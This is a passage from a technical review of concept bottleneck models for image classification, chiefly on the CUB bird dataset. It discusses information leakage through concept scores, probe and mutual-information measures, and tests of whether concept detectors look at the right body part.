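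Lockhart and colleagues, by contrast, attribute leakage solely to soft scores. The two accounts are compatible for two concepts that are never true, because the network fails to ignore irrelevant variation and soft scores pass it on. With many concepts, hard scores can pass it on too, since 112 yes-or-no answers are enough to encode a bird's species.

### Later versions of the test

Recent work still uses irrelevant concepts but mostly no longer uses missing digits. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* ranks a dataset's concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the answer, from weakest to strongest. It then compares two classifiers that use the same weak concepts, one given the true labels and the other given the model's predictions. If the second classifier performs much better, the predictions are probably leaking information about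 the answer. Researchers can use this test on an existing dataset without inventing a task.

Park shuffles the concept labels so that they no longer carry information about the answer. A model that relies on what its concepts mean should then do no better than chance, which is 10% on a set of photographs with ten classes. Park also compares a model's accuracy when it uses its predicted concepts with its accuracy when it uses the true ones. True concepts helped Park's model and two others, but sharply lowered the accuracy of a model trained without human concept labels. A drop like this suggests leakage, although it can also occur because the final layer wasn't trained on exact yes-or-no values.

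Digits still appear in tests of other problems. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) colours odd digits green and even digits red or blue for training, then swaps the colours for testing. A model that fails has relied on colour instead of the digit, but the failure doesn't show that its concept scores carry hidden information. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) replaces digit identity with measured properties such as thickness and slant, each sorted into small, medium or large. These concepts are more like bird attributes, because several apply to each image.

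### What the missing digits can establish

The missing-digits experiment is enough to refute the claim that leakage requires joint training. It is a good counterexample because the expected accuracy is known exactly and Lockhart and colleagues obtained a result close to the original.

The 19-point figure is much less general because it comes from a setup in which the concepts carried no information, a single direction of variation nearly separated odd from even, and the label predictor was flexible enough to use tiny differences between scores. Lockhart and colleagues found that putting the named digits back was enough to make the leak much smaller.

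In another artificial task, the size of the leak depended on how the concept network passed on its predictions. Mahinpei and colleagues used three mutually exclusive concepts whose true labels gave an accuracy of 74.5%. With the same data and concepts, accuracy rose to 95.9% when the network passed on raw scores, and to 89.5% when a sigmoid converted those scores into probabilities. The excess over the true labels was about 21 points with raw scores and 15 with probabilities.

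Whether leakage does any harm is a separate question. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts will often be too inaccurate to be useful. He calls leakage benign if the model keeps the useful information that the named concepts lack and holds the information about each named concept in the part of the model that a correction changes.

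The missing-digits model fails the first condition because each concept is a single number, with no separate place for extra information. Correcting both concepts to "absent" would give the label predictor the same input for every image and reduce its accuracy to 50%. A model with separate unnamed units could keep its accuracy after a correction, but Verghese and colleagues prove that a correction can still do harm when the second condition holds exactly and the first holds almost exactly.

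Espinosa Zarlenga also points out that leakage is hard to measure in larger models. When a model represents each concept as a long list of continuous numbers, researchers can only estimate how much extra information the list contains, or use indirect tests such as the one with the missing digits.

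## Probes and information measures on bird models

In the missing-digits experiment, a model that uses only what its concepts name must score exactly 50%. Researchers have no such figure for bird models, so they measure how much a trained model's concept scores reveal about the species, either by training probes on the scores or by calculating the information each score contains.

### Which concepts matter to the model

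In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) compared bird models with a "concept oracle", a label predictor that receives the true concepts. If a joint model uses its concepts as intended, the concepts that matter most to it should also matter most to the oracle. They measured importance with Integrated Gradients, which moves the inputs gradually from a neutral starting point to their actual values and credits each input with its share of the change in the output.

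The importance values of the joint model and the oracle had an R² of 0.24, so each set accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. The sequential model's values were closer to the oracle's, with an R² of 0.47. The R² between the joint and sequential models' values was only 0.07. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that the models use their concepts as proxies that carry information about the species.

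I would expect some disagreement even between models that use their concepts properly.

 

With class-level labels, a few groups of concepts are enough to identify most species, so two label predictors can rely on different concepts and both be right. Margeloiu and colleagues don't report the agreement between two separately trained oracles, which would show how much agreement is normal. The sequential model is the more useful comparison because its concept network was trained without species labels. More than half of the variation in importance is still unexplained for that model, so joint training can't be the only reason for the low agreement.

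Their other main test used knee x-rays. They trained models with only one of the ten concepts at a time and measured the typical error in the severity grade. The joint models had errors of 0.44–0.50, far below the oracle's 0.59–0.80, so they must have used information that the single concept didn't provide. With all ten concepts, the joint model's error was 0.42, so the other nine hardly helped it. The sequential models also beat the oracle for nine of the ten concepts, though by less than 0.1. This fits the missing-digits result, where information also leaked without joint training.

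A bird version of the one-concept test would be very strict. A single yes-or-no concept divides the 200 species into two groups, so a classifier can do no better than pick one species from each group and always name it. With true class-level concepts, it would be right for about 1% of photographs.

### Three gaps

Saralajew and colleagues tested whether the concept scores of trained models contain enough information to explain their species accuracy. They trained joint CBMs and CEMs, froze them, and fitted linear probes to predict the species. One probe received the concept scores and another received the same scores rounded to yes or no. For the CEM, a third probe received the vectors that the model's own label predictor uses. The differences in accuracy give three gaps:

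- The bypass gap is the model's own species accuracy minus the accuracy of the probe on its scores. A large gap suggests that the model uses information that the scores don't contain.
- The encoding gap is the accuracy lost by rounding the scores. It measures how much the probe relies on differences between, say, 0.6 and 0.9.
- The embedding gap is how much better a probe does with the CEM's vectors than with its scores.

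| Model and labels | Own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on vectors | Bypass gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CEM, class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% | 7.2 |
| CBM, class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – | 3.6 |
| CEM, per-image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% | 15.3 |
| CBM, per-image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – | 1.0 |

A bypass gap is expected in a CEM because its label predictor receives 16 numbers for each concept. The embedding gaps, 5.3 points with class-level labels and 16.3 with per-image labels, show that the missing information is in the embedding vectors. A linear probe on those vectors matches or nearly matches the model's own accuracy, so a weak probe can't explain much of the difference.

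The CBM's gap needs another explanation, because the final layer of a CBM receives only the concept scores. Saralajew and colleagues note that this layer was trained together with the image network, whereas they fitted the probe afterwards, and that this could explain part of the gap. If the final layer really has no other input, something like this must explain all of it. In that case, the CBM's 3.6-point gap is a rough guide to the method's error. Compared with that, the CEM's 7.2-point gap with class-level labels looks modest, but its 15.3-point gap with per-image labels is much harder to dismiss.

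Rounding had almost no effect with class-level labels. With per-image labels, it reduced the accuracy of probes on the CEM's scores to 38.8%, close to the 37.5% that classifiers reach from the workers' answers. Probes on the CBM's rounded scores still reached 52.1%, so its yes-or-no answers identify species better than the workers' answers it learned from. As with the agreement figures for models trained on per-image labels, this could be because the model averages out the workers' mistakes or because it recognises the species, and probe accuracy isn't enough to determine which.

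### Shrinking the visible patch

Saralajew and colleagues built a family of models, varying one part at a time, to find out how information about the species gets into the concept scores. Each model compares every location in the image with a learned pattern for each concept and uses the best match as that concept's score. They trained most versions only on class-level concept labels. A linear probe then predicted the species from the frozen scores, so no version could bypass its concepts.

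The researchers mainly changed how much of the image each location in the network could draw on. A location in a standard ResNet-50 can draw on most or all of the photograph, while one in a BagNet, a related kind of network, depends only on a small square patch. They cropped the photographs around the bird and resized them to 224 pixels across.

| Visible to each location | Share of the image | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
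| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most or all of the image (ResNet-50) | – | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 2.2% | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 0.6% | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 0.2% | 76.2% | 16% |
| 33 × 33 pixels, joint training | 2.2% | 70.6% | 55% |

Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the ResNet-50 scores comes from beyond a local patch.

But a small patch also makes concepts harder to detect without shortcuts, since a long bill or a striped back may not fit inside it. Between the first two rows of the table, the share of wrong concept labels rises from 4.2% to 9.6%. A model that gets more concepts wrong will identify fewer species even if it never used a shortcut. The fall from 72% to 43% therefore reflects the loss of both shortcuts and useful evidence, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

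The joint-training result is stronger evidence, because the patch size stays the same. Adding a species loss raised the species accuracy recoverable from the scores from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%. If this gain came from detecting the concepts more precisely, concept accuracy should have risen. A badly placed cut-off between "present" and "absent" does not fully explain the fall, because the scores also became worse at ranking photographs that have a concept above those that don't, dropping from 83% to 72%.

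When all concepts shared one set of features, the species accuracy recoverable from the concept scores fell from 72% to 65% with ResNet-50 and from 43% to 21% with 33-pixel patches. Concept accuracy also fell sharply. Saralajew and colleagues attribute this to their scoring method, which forces different concepts in the same patch to compete.

The other choice is whether the size of a score can depend on the overall strength of the image features. An ordinary concept score is

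w·z = |w| × |z| × cos θ,

where z contains the image features, w contains the concept's weights, and θ is the angle between them. The angle measures how well the features match the concept, while a long z can raise many scores at once. In one CBM, fixing both lengths at 1 reduced species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%, but concept accuracy only from 82.8% to 81.6%. The lengths evidently mattered for recognising species. That model was weak to begin with, however, and fixing the lengths also limits how confident its scores can be.

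Saralajew and colleagues note that their most constrained model, at 43%, falls near the 37.5% reference, and infer that its scores carry about as much species information as the annotations do. But this comparison mixes the two kinds of label, because the model was trained on class-level labels, whose true values identify every species, while the reference comes from per-image labels. With per-image training, the same design reached only 25%.

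They acknowledge several other limits. They studied one dataset with one set of 112 concepts, and didn't test interventions or try every combination of design choices. Replacing the image network may change more than the patch size. Their standard CBMs and CEMs used a different network and uncropped photographs, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. They interpret the experiment as evidence about how species information enters concept scores, not as an exact breakdown of any model's accuracy.

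### Measuring information one concept at a time

Probe results depend on the probe, so some researchers measure information directly. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the species y before anything else is known. The mutual information I(c; y) is how much knowing the value of concept c reduces that uncertainty.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use these quantities to define concept-to-label leakage, which they call concepts-task leakage (CTL). For concept i, with true value c_i and predicted value ĉ_i,

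CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y)).

The score is positive when the prediction reveals more about the species than the true concept does. A model's overall CTL is the average score over its concepts. A companion measure compares how much pairs of concepts reveal about each other.

To validate CTL, Parisini and colleagues compared it with an intervention test. They took the species accuracy of a label predictor trained on true concepts and subtracted the model's own accuracy after correcting all its concepts. A large difference means that the model's final layer relies on something other than the true concepts. Across soft bird models with different training settings, this difference had a correlation of 0.72 with CTL, so CTL accounts for about half of its variation. An earlier measure based on extra neural networks had a correlation of only 0.44, which was not statistically significant.

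Alshami and colleagues adopted CTL for CBM-Bench. They found almost no leakage in hard models on any of their three datasets, and more in soft ones. On the bird dataset, reducing the concept-loss weight by a factor of a thousand made little difference to the soft models' scores.

Parisini and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from a CTL score calculated from a CEM's concept probabilities, because the label predictor uses the concept vectors instead. They found that stronger concept training reduced leakage in the probabilities but left the vectors with more information about other concepts. Mutual information estimates also depend on how many numbers a representation contains, so subtracting the estimate for a single true value from the estimate for a 16-number vector would be misleading. The researchers therefore compared CEMs only with one another.

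### How a model with no leakage can identify most species

The CTL results seem to contradict the probe results. Hard models have almost no leakage by CTL, yet Saralajew and colleagues could predict species from rounded scores with about 69% accuracy. Alshami and colleagues' own hard models classify the species correctly in 72–73% of the photographs.

The explanation lies in the class-level labels. Suppose that the 200 species are equally common and a concept is true of 20 of them. The uncertainty about the species is

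H(y) = log₂ 200 ≈ 7.64 bits.

The species fully determines the true concept, so the concept's information about the species equals its own entropy:

I(c; y) = H(c) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits.

Now suppose that a hard model also predicts "present" for 10% of photographs. A yes-or-no value with that frequency has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and it can't reveal more about anything than its entropy. Therefore

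I(ĉ; y) ≤ H(ĉ) ≈ 0.47 bits = I(c; y),

and CTL is exactly zero. The argument doesn't depend on what makes the model answer "present". A "black wing" unit could respond to heads, or to 20 species with white wings, and its leakage would still be zero. If the unit answered "present" too often, for 15% of photographs, its entropy would be 0.61 bits and its CTL could be at most 0.018.

A whole list of concepts is much more informative than any one of them. If they divided the species ideally, 17 concepts of this kind could identify a species, since 17 × 0.47 bits is more than 7.64 bits. Real concepts overlap, but there are 112 of them. CTL compares each concept only with its own label, so it doesn't test what the whole list reveals.

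Saralajew and colleagues also identified species from a CEM's rounded scores without training a probe. They compared the 112 rounded scores with each species' row of class-level labels and chose the species whose row had the fewest differences. This gave the right species for 70.5% of photographs and matched the CEM's own species prediction for 79.5%. On average, the rounded scores differed from the nearest row in only about four places. A hard model that identified the species and then output its row would behave in much the same way, and its CTL would be close to zero.

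Soft scores can exceed the limit because they have more than two values. In the example above, suppose the model gives ten of the 20 species a score of 0.9 and the other ten 0.99. Both scores mean "present", but the difference adds 0.1 bits of information about the species, for a CTL of 0.013. Even a small positive CTL is therefore informative on birds, while a zero from a hard model provides very little information.

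Per-image labels would make the measure more useful. If workers report the concept for 80% of the photographs of those 20 species and for about 2% of the others, which again makes 10% overall, the true labels contain only about 0.26 bits about the species. A unit that recognised the species and always gave the usual label for that species would contain 0.47 bits, for a CTL of about 0.03. But a perfect wing detector would get the same score if the wings were constant within each species and the irregularities came from the workers' mistakes.

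### Purity and deletion

Alshami and colleagues use two further tests to examine the concept list. Purity measures whether each true concept matches one predicted concept and no other. For every pair, they calculate the variation of information,

VI = H(true | predicted) + H(predicted | true),

which is zero if each value determines the other. They convert it to an agreement score, 1 / (1 + VI), and subtract the second-best agreement for each true concept from the best. Purity is the average of these differences.

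Hard models had higher purity than soft ones on all three datasets. Part of this advantage follows from the formula, since any variation among scores that all mean "present" adds to H(predicted | true). The highest possible purity depends on the dataset's concepts. If the concepts are independent and each is true of 10% of photographs, a perfect prediction has an agreement of 1 with its own concept and about 0.52 with any other, so purity can't exceed 0.48. If each is instead true of half the photographs, the maximum is 0.67. Purity is therefore useful for comparing models on the same dataset but not for comparing datasets.

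Like CTL, purity can't detect lookup, because a perfect lookup model would have the highest purity that the labels allow.

The deletion test measures how many concepts a model needs. For each species, Alshami and colleagues rank the concepts by how much the species' score changes when they set a concept's input to zero. They then delete the concepts in that order and record how the model's species accuracy changes. An insertion test starts with every concept deleted and restores the most useful ones first. The area under the accuracy curve from each test is roughly the average accuracy during that test.

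| Model | Deletion (lower means fewer concepts matter) | Insertion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard CBMs (three designs) | 0.07–0.09 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft CBM | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| MCBM | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| CEM | 0.47 | 0.71 |

The other models lose most of their accuracy after a few deletions, but the CEM keeps much of its accuracy for far longer. Its insertion result is similar to the others', so a few concepts can be enough for it, but its other concepts also contain plenty of evidence. This fits the probe results, since any of its vectors can carry information about the species. A short list of the CEM's most important concepts could therefore be sufficient for an answer without being necessary for it.

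The exact values need some caution because the ranking uses the correct species. For each photograph, the concepts that most affect the right answer return first, which probably helps the model somewhat. The soft CBM averages about 74% accuracy during insertion, compared with 70% when all its concepts are in place. Deletion also differs between models. Setting a probability to zero marks a concept as absent, while setting a CEM's vector to zero gives the label predictor an input unlike those it was trained on.

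### The claim that there was never a bottleneck

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows directly from the training objective. The concept loss rewards a unit for containing enough information to predict its concept but does not penalise it for containing anything else. A unit could even encode the entire photograph and still satisfy the objective, provided the concept remained easy to read from the unit.

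In their terms, a standard CBM makes each unit a sufficient representation of its concept but not a minimal one. Their remedy, the minimal CBM (the MCBM in the comparisons above), adds a loss for the missing requirement:

1. Assign a fixed target to each concept value, such as 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent".
2. During training, penalise the squared distance between the unit's value and the target for the true concept.
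3. Add random noise to the unit, so that small differences between values become less useful.
4. Set the strength of the penalty with a weight, γ.

The fixed targets also simplify corrections. To mark a concept as present, a person sets the unit to 3, whereas the standard method requires estimating a suitable value from the scores on the training photographs.

To measure leakage on birds, Almudévar and colleagues gave the models the concepts from 12 randomly chosen attribute groups and hid the other 15. They then tested how much a model's internal values helped a small neural network predict the hidden attributes, beyond what the 12 known groups revealed. They report the reduction in uncertainty about the hidden attributes as a percentage.

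| Model | Leakage about hidden attributes | Species accuracy | Concept accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 3.8 ± 1.0% | 77.4% | – |
| Standard CBM | 3.8 ± 0.8% | 77.6% | 96.3% |
| CEM | 3.9 ± 1.1% | 77.5% | 96.3% |
| Minimal CBM, weak penalty | 3.4 ± 0.9% | 78.3% | 96.3% |
| Minimal CBM, strong penalty | 2.4 ± 1.0% | 73.5% | 95.8% |

The standard CBM leaked as much as a network with no concept training, which supports the title's claim. The benefit of the remedy is less clear, because the ranges overlap and the strong penalty lowered species accuracy by about four points. The results were much clearer on a dataset of computer-generated shapes, where the standard CBM leaked 18.1% and the strongest penalty reduced this to zero.

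The bird figures are probably small because of the labels. A concept accuracy of 96% suggests that the experiment used class-level labels, in which case the true answers for 12 groups would nearly identify the species. Since the species also determines the hidden attributes, little uncertainty remains for a leak to reduce.

The penalty can't prevent lookup on such labels either. It requires a unit to depend only on the value of its concept, and a model that recognises the species and outputs that species' row of concept values satisfies this perfectly. The penalty doesn't constrain which part of the photograph a unit uses.

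The design's effect on concept accuracy also varies between studies. Almudévar and colleagues report about 96%, while Alshami and colleagues measured 72%. The two groups used different training settings, so anyone adopting the design should recheck concept accuracy.

### Concepts labelled by foundation models

One response to the problems with the bird labels is to replace them. Some concept-based models learn instead from estimates made by a vision-language model, which is trained on many images paired with text.

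*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* tested three such designs on three datasets, including CUB. It gave each design the experts' list of concepts, to separate the quality of the machine's concept labels from the choice of concepts. The machine's labels still differed considerably from the human ones in some tasks. Models could also predict the final label correctly from poor concepts, and concept accuracy was not strongly correlated with the other measures of concept quality.

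One of those measures, leakage, is the full version of the test described earlier. It compares true and predicted concepts using only the concept least related to the answer, then the two least related, and so on up to the whole list. It averages the cases in which the predicted concepts do better and divides by the room for improvement that the true concepts leave. Unlike CTL, it considers groups of concepts together. But on class-level bird labels it can detect a leak only while the list is short, because as the list grows, the true concepts alone soon identify most of the species.

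Another measure, disentanglement, tests whether each predicted concept is useful for predicting only one true concept. A program first estimates how useful predicted concept i is for each of the k true ones and converts these values into shares P_ij that add up to 1. The score is

D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_k P_ij.

The measure is 1 if a single true concept has the whole share and 0 if all shares are equal. A model can have accurate concepts and still do poorly on it, for instance if its "black crown" score also helps to predict leg colour.

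Unlike class-level labels, machine labels can differ between photographs of the same species, but they don't necessarily describe what is visible. A vision-language model that recognises a crow may rate "black legs" highly even when the legs are hidden, and a concept-based model trained on its ratings would learn the same error.

### When extra information is benign

Researchers disagree about whether leakage is always a fault. Parisini and colleagues give an example where it would be dangerous. In it, a model recommends cancer treatment from concepts that describe a local biopsy, such as tumour grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the model encodes signs of spread in the "tumour grade" score, a doctor who corrects the grade also changes this hidden information, and the new recommendation may make no medical sense.

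Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage in models with incomplete concept lists only under certain conditions. In the tumour example, the model would have to keep signs of spread separate from tumour grade, so that correcting the grade left them intact. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be benign, and argue only that researchers should find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

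Missing concepts make leakage worse. Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts from five datasets, including CUB, and trained soft CBMs with three levels of concept supervision. Leakage increased in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On CUB, the removal lowered the accuracy possible with true concepts from 100% to 83.6%.

Whether the full bird list is incomplete depends on the labels. Saralajew and colleagues describe CUB as incomplete because the workers' per-image answers support only 37.5% accuracy. With class-level labels, the same 112 concepts identify every species with 100% accuracy, so in principle a model needs no other information. Incompleteness can therefore justify extra information in a model trained on per-image labels, or on a reduced list such as CUB-Incomplete, but not in one trained on the full class-level set. In practice, that model may still need extra information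 to compensate for mistakes in detecting the concepts.

The CEM is the main test case. Parisini and colleagues point to earlier results in which its species accuracy stayed about the same after researchers removed up to 90% of the bird concepts. This is an advantage if the goal is an accurate model that people can partly correct. It also shows that most of that accuracy does not come from the named concepts. Parisini and colleagues consider CEMs poorly suited to high-risk uses.

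Parisini and colleagues also found a reason to be careful with the usual evidence that a CEM's leakage is benign, namely that corrections improve its answers. During training, predicted concepts are randomly replaced with their true values, and each replacement selects the vector that matches the truth. The model can therefore reduce its loss by putting more information about the species into the matching vectors than into the others. They measured this difference on the birds, and it was larger in models trained with more frequent replacements and stronger concept supervision. When a person corrects "black wing" in such a model, the answer may improve partly because the correction selects a vector that is more informative about the species, regardless of what that vector encodes about the wing.

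## Spatial tests on birds: does the wing concept look at the wing?

A model that recognises a species and fills in its usual attributes can get nearly every class-level concept right, and neither concept accuracy nor probes can rule this out. Body-part locations allow a more direct test. CUB records the positions of 15 parts in each photograph and marks which are hidden. These positions vary between photographs even when the concept labels don't. If the "black wing" score depends on the wing, the image region that affects the score should move with the wing. A concept score is called grounded if it responds to the part of the image a person would look at for that concept.

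The locations are single points, so they don't show where a wing ends. They also don't help with concepts such as overall size, which don't belong to any particular part.

The weakest tests produce a picture of where the evidence for a concept seems to be. Localisation scores are stronger because they count how often that evidence falls on the right part. Removal tests are stronger still because they change the photograph and measure the effect on the concept score.

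### Saliency maps

A saliency map shades each pixel by its estimated contribution to a score. Margeloiu and colleagues used three methods to make these maps for bird concepts. The simplest uses the gradient, or how fast the score changes when a pixel changes slightly. The second, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients over noisy copies of the photograph. The third is Integrated Gradients.

The maps highlighted the whole bird for "wing pattern", and none of the three methods highlighted the leg for "leg colour". Both results held for jointly and independently trained models, so joint training can't be the only cause.

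The photographs came from the training set, and both models had predicted the concepts in them correctly. The maps therefore suggest that a model can predict a leg concept correctly for reasons unrelated to the leg. But there are only a few examples, and no count of how often this happens.

A map can also misrepresent the model. If a wing is so clearly black that making any one pixel slightly lighter leaves the score unchanged, the gradient on the wing is close to zero, even though painting the whole wing white would change the answer. Integrated Gradients reduces this problem, but its result depends on the starting image, which was random noise for the "wing pattern" maps. Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods are poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. Their maps are fairly weak evidence on their own, but they are a good reason to run better tests.

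### Counting hits on the right part

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced visual inspection with a score:

1. Crop the photograph to the bird and resize it.
2. Make a map for one concept. If the model has no maps of its own, use Grad-CAM++, which combines the network's internal feature maps according to their influence on the concept score.
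3. Draw a box of 90 by 90 pixels around the map's highest point.
4. Count a hit if the annotated body part is inside the box.

If C is the number of concepts and I_c is the set of photographs that contain concept c, the score is

S = (1/C) Σ_c (1/|I_c|) Σ_{x in I_c} hit(c, x).

They tested each design on five convolutional networks and three vision transformers, a newer type of image network.

| Model | Hits, convolutional networks | Hits, transformers |
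| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary CBM | 19–26% | 12–14% |
| Hard CBM | 21–28% | 10–16% |
| Label-free CBM | 28–32% | 12–18% |
| Concept layer added to a trained network | 34–46% | 11–16% |
| Their own model | 63–71% | 42–47% |

If the resized images are 224 pixels across, as is usual, the box covers 16% of the image, so a box placed at random would score up to about 16%. On transformers, the older designs score little or no higher. The ordinary CBM with the highest species accuracy (81.5%) had the lowest localisation score (11.7%).

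The maps may account for part of the drop on transformers, because Grad-CAM++ was designed for convolutional networks. Huang and colleagues chose it because it gave the older models their best results. But their own model produces its own maps, so the comparison can't fully separate better grounding from better maps.

The model compares each location in the image with learned patterns for body parts, instead of averaging the whole image before predicting concepts. Training doesn't use part locations, but one training term does use a list of which concepts belong to the same part. That term pulls the maps of "black wing" and "striped wing" together and pushes the maps of wing and belly concepts apart. On one network, adding this term raised the score from 52.4% to 64.1%.

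### Different maps, different rankings

Huang's score uses only the highest point of a map. The energy pointing game, which Alshami and colleagues include in CBM-Bench, uses all of it. Let A⁺ be the map with its negative values set to zero, and let M be 1 inside the annotated region and 0 outside. Then

EPG = Σ M·A⁺ / Σ A⁺,

where both sums run over all pixels. The result is the share of positive evidence that falls inside the region. A map spread evenly over the photograph would score the region's share of the area.

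Alshami and colleagues calculated the score with three kinds of map. Grad-CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM++, gives coarse patches. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies those patches by a finer gradient map, and Input×Gradient multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient.

| Model | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input×Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soft CBM | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| CEM | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
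| MCBM | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Hard CBMs (three designs) | 0.34–0.38 | 0.65–0.68 | 0.26–0.29 |

The same soft CBM has either 28% or 65% of its evidence in the right region, depending on the map. The choice of map also changes how the models rank. MCBM comes last with Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM but ties for first with Input×Gradient. The rank correlation (1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones) is 0.54 between Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM, and −0.03 between Input×Gradient and either of the others. With six models, even 0.54 could easily be chance, so a claim that one bird model is better grounded than another needs support from more than one kind of map.

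The size of the annotated region also matters. CUB marks body parts with clicked points, and the masks whose sizes Alshami and colleagues list for it cover whole birds, averaging 5–22% of the image depending on the species. If the test uses these masks, a score of 0.40 means that 40% of the evidence is somewhere on the bird, and a "wing" concept that responds to the head would pass.

Alshami and colleagues also introduce semantic coherence, a measure that needs no part annotations. For every photograph with a given concept, they average the visual features from a separate image network, giving more weight to pixels that the map highlights. The score is the mean cosine similarity between these averages over all pairs of photographs. On birds, the six models score 46–52%. A high score would mean that a concept keeps highlighting similar-looking things, but they could be the wrong things, since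 a "wing" unit that always responded to heads would also be coherent.

### The head as a stand-in for the rest of the bird

Saralajew and colleagues avoided attribution maps by using the small-patch model from their patch-size experiment. Each of its concept scores comes from a single 33-by-33-pixel patch, which the researchers could identify exactly.

They counted a hit if the centre of the patch was within about 34 pixels of the right body part, in images 224 pixels across. They included only cases where the concept was present, the worker was at least fairly certain, the part was visible and the model had predicted the concept. This left roughly 68,000 cases for the model trained on class-level labels and 77,000 for the one trained on per-image labels.

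| Concepts about the | Hits, class-level labels | Hits, per-image labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the model based most of its body, wing and tail scores on the head. A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7% of the image, so patches chosen at random would hit a part up to 7% of the time. Tail patches hit the tail only 1% of the time, so the model was systematically using something else. What it used was usually on the bird, since about 95% of the patches were within half an image width of the right part.

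The 80% for head concepts is weaker evidence than it looks. If nearly every concept responds to the head, head concepts will score hits even if the "black crown" unit can't distinguish a crown from a beak.

Identical labels within a species encourage this shortcut. In an invented example, 100 photographs show a species with a black tail and distinctive head markings. The tail is visible in 70 of them and the head in 98. One detector outputs "black tail" only when a black tail is visible, and another outputs it whenever it finds the distinctive head.

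| Detector responds to | Mistakes, class-level labels | Mistakes, accurate per-image labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tail | 30 | 0 |
| Head | 2 | About 30 |

Class-level labels mark the tail as black in all 100 photographs, including the 30 where it is hidden, so training penalises a detector that reports a black tail only when the tail is visible. With accurate per-image labels, training instead penalises a detector that reports a black tail when the tail is hidden. The workers who made the actual per-image labels also made mistakes, which may be one reason why the model trained on those labels still found so few tails and legs.

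Correlated concepts can have a similar effect without class-level labels. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, give a bound for a detector that ignores its own concept and uses only others. Suppose s other concepts are each present in at least a share β of photographs, and each one, when present, predicts the missing concept with an error of at most α. Then the detector's error can be as low as

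α + (1 − β)^s.

With ten such concepts, β = 0.3 and α = 0.02, this is 0.02 + 0.028, or about 5%. A tail detector could reach about 95% concept accuracy without using the tail. The formula treats the other concepts as independent, but real concepts overlap, so the detector might need more than ten in practice.

Per-image labels improved the overall hit rate only from 42% to 48%. Saralajew and colleagues ran a stricter test on pairs of concepts that share a description but belong to different parts, such as a white belly and a white throat. They checked whether the patch for one concept was closer to its own part than to the other part. The patch was closer to its own part in 51.9% of cases with class-level labels and 56.9% with per-image labels, compared with 50% for guessing. Per-image labels evidently weaken the bias towards heads but do little to teach the model which white patch is the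 belly.

### Removing the evidence

A perfect localisation score wouldn't prove that a concept depends on the right part. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, point out that the features at one location in a deep network can encode information from elsewhere in the image. A map could therefore peak on the wing while the concept's score depended on the head. They add that covering any region may change the concept's score because it damages the photograph, so a removal test needs a control region.

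Huang and colleagues give an example of removal without a control. In one photograph, an ordinary CBM gave "grey forehead" a probability of 86.4%, and it still gave 82.7% after they removed the bird's head.

Raman and colleagues ran the test systematically, with controls. They blacked out the pixels around a part, up to 30% of the image width away, except those closer to a different part. For each concept, they measured the average change in score after masking its own part and after masking unrelated parts.

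| Model | Own part masked | Unrelated part masked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |

A grounded model should have a high number in the first column and one close to zero in the second. None of the four models shows this pattern. The first column can't be very high, because it averages over all concepts and about 80% of the class-level labels are "absent". Even if every "present" score fell from 1 to 0 and the rest stayed at zero, the average change would be only about 0.2. So the ordinary CBM responds noticeably to masking, but it responds almost as much when the mask is in the wrong place. The CEM and the probabilistic CBM, which represents each concept as a distribution over vectors, hardly respond to either mask.

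Saralajew and colleagues describe the CEM and probabilistic results as a change of at most 3.5 points in concept accuracy. But the formula measures scores, and a score can fall from 0.95 to 0.60 without changing the prediction from yes to no.

The pattern was the same when Raman and colleagues filled the masks with average colours instead of black. Confident predictions about the tail also changed little when they enlarged its mask and let it cover neighbouring parts. The researchers suspect that the models predict the tail's colour from the chest.

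Label-free models give similar results in other work. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) includes a test that deletes the region a concept refers to. Saralajew and colleagues report that concept scores kept 87–90% of their value after the deletion.

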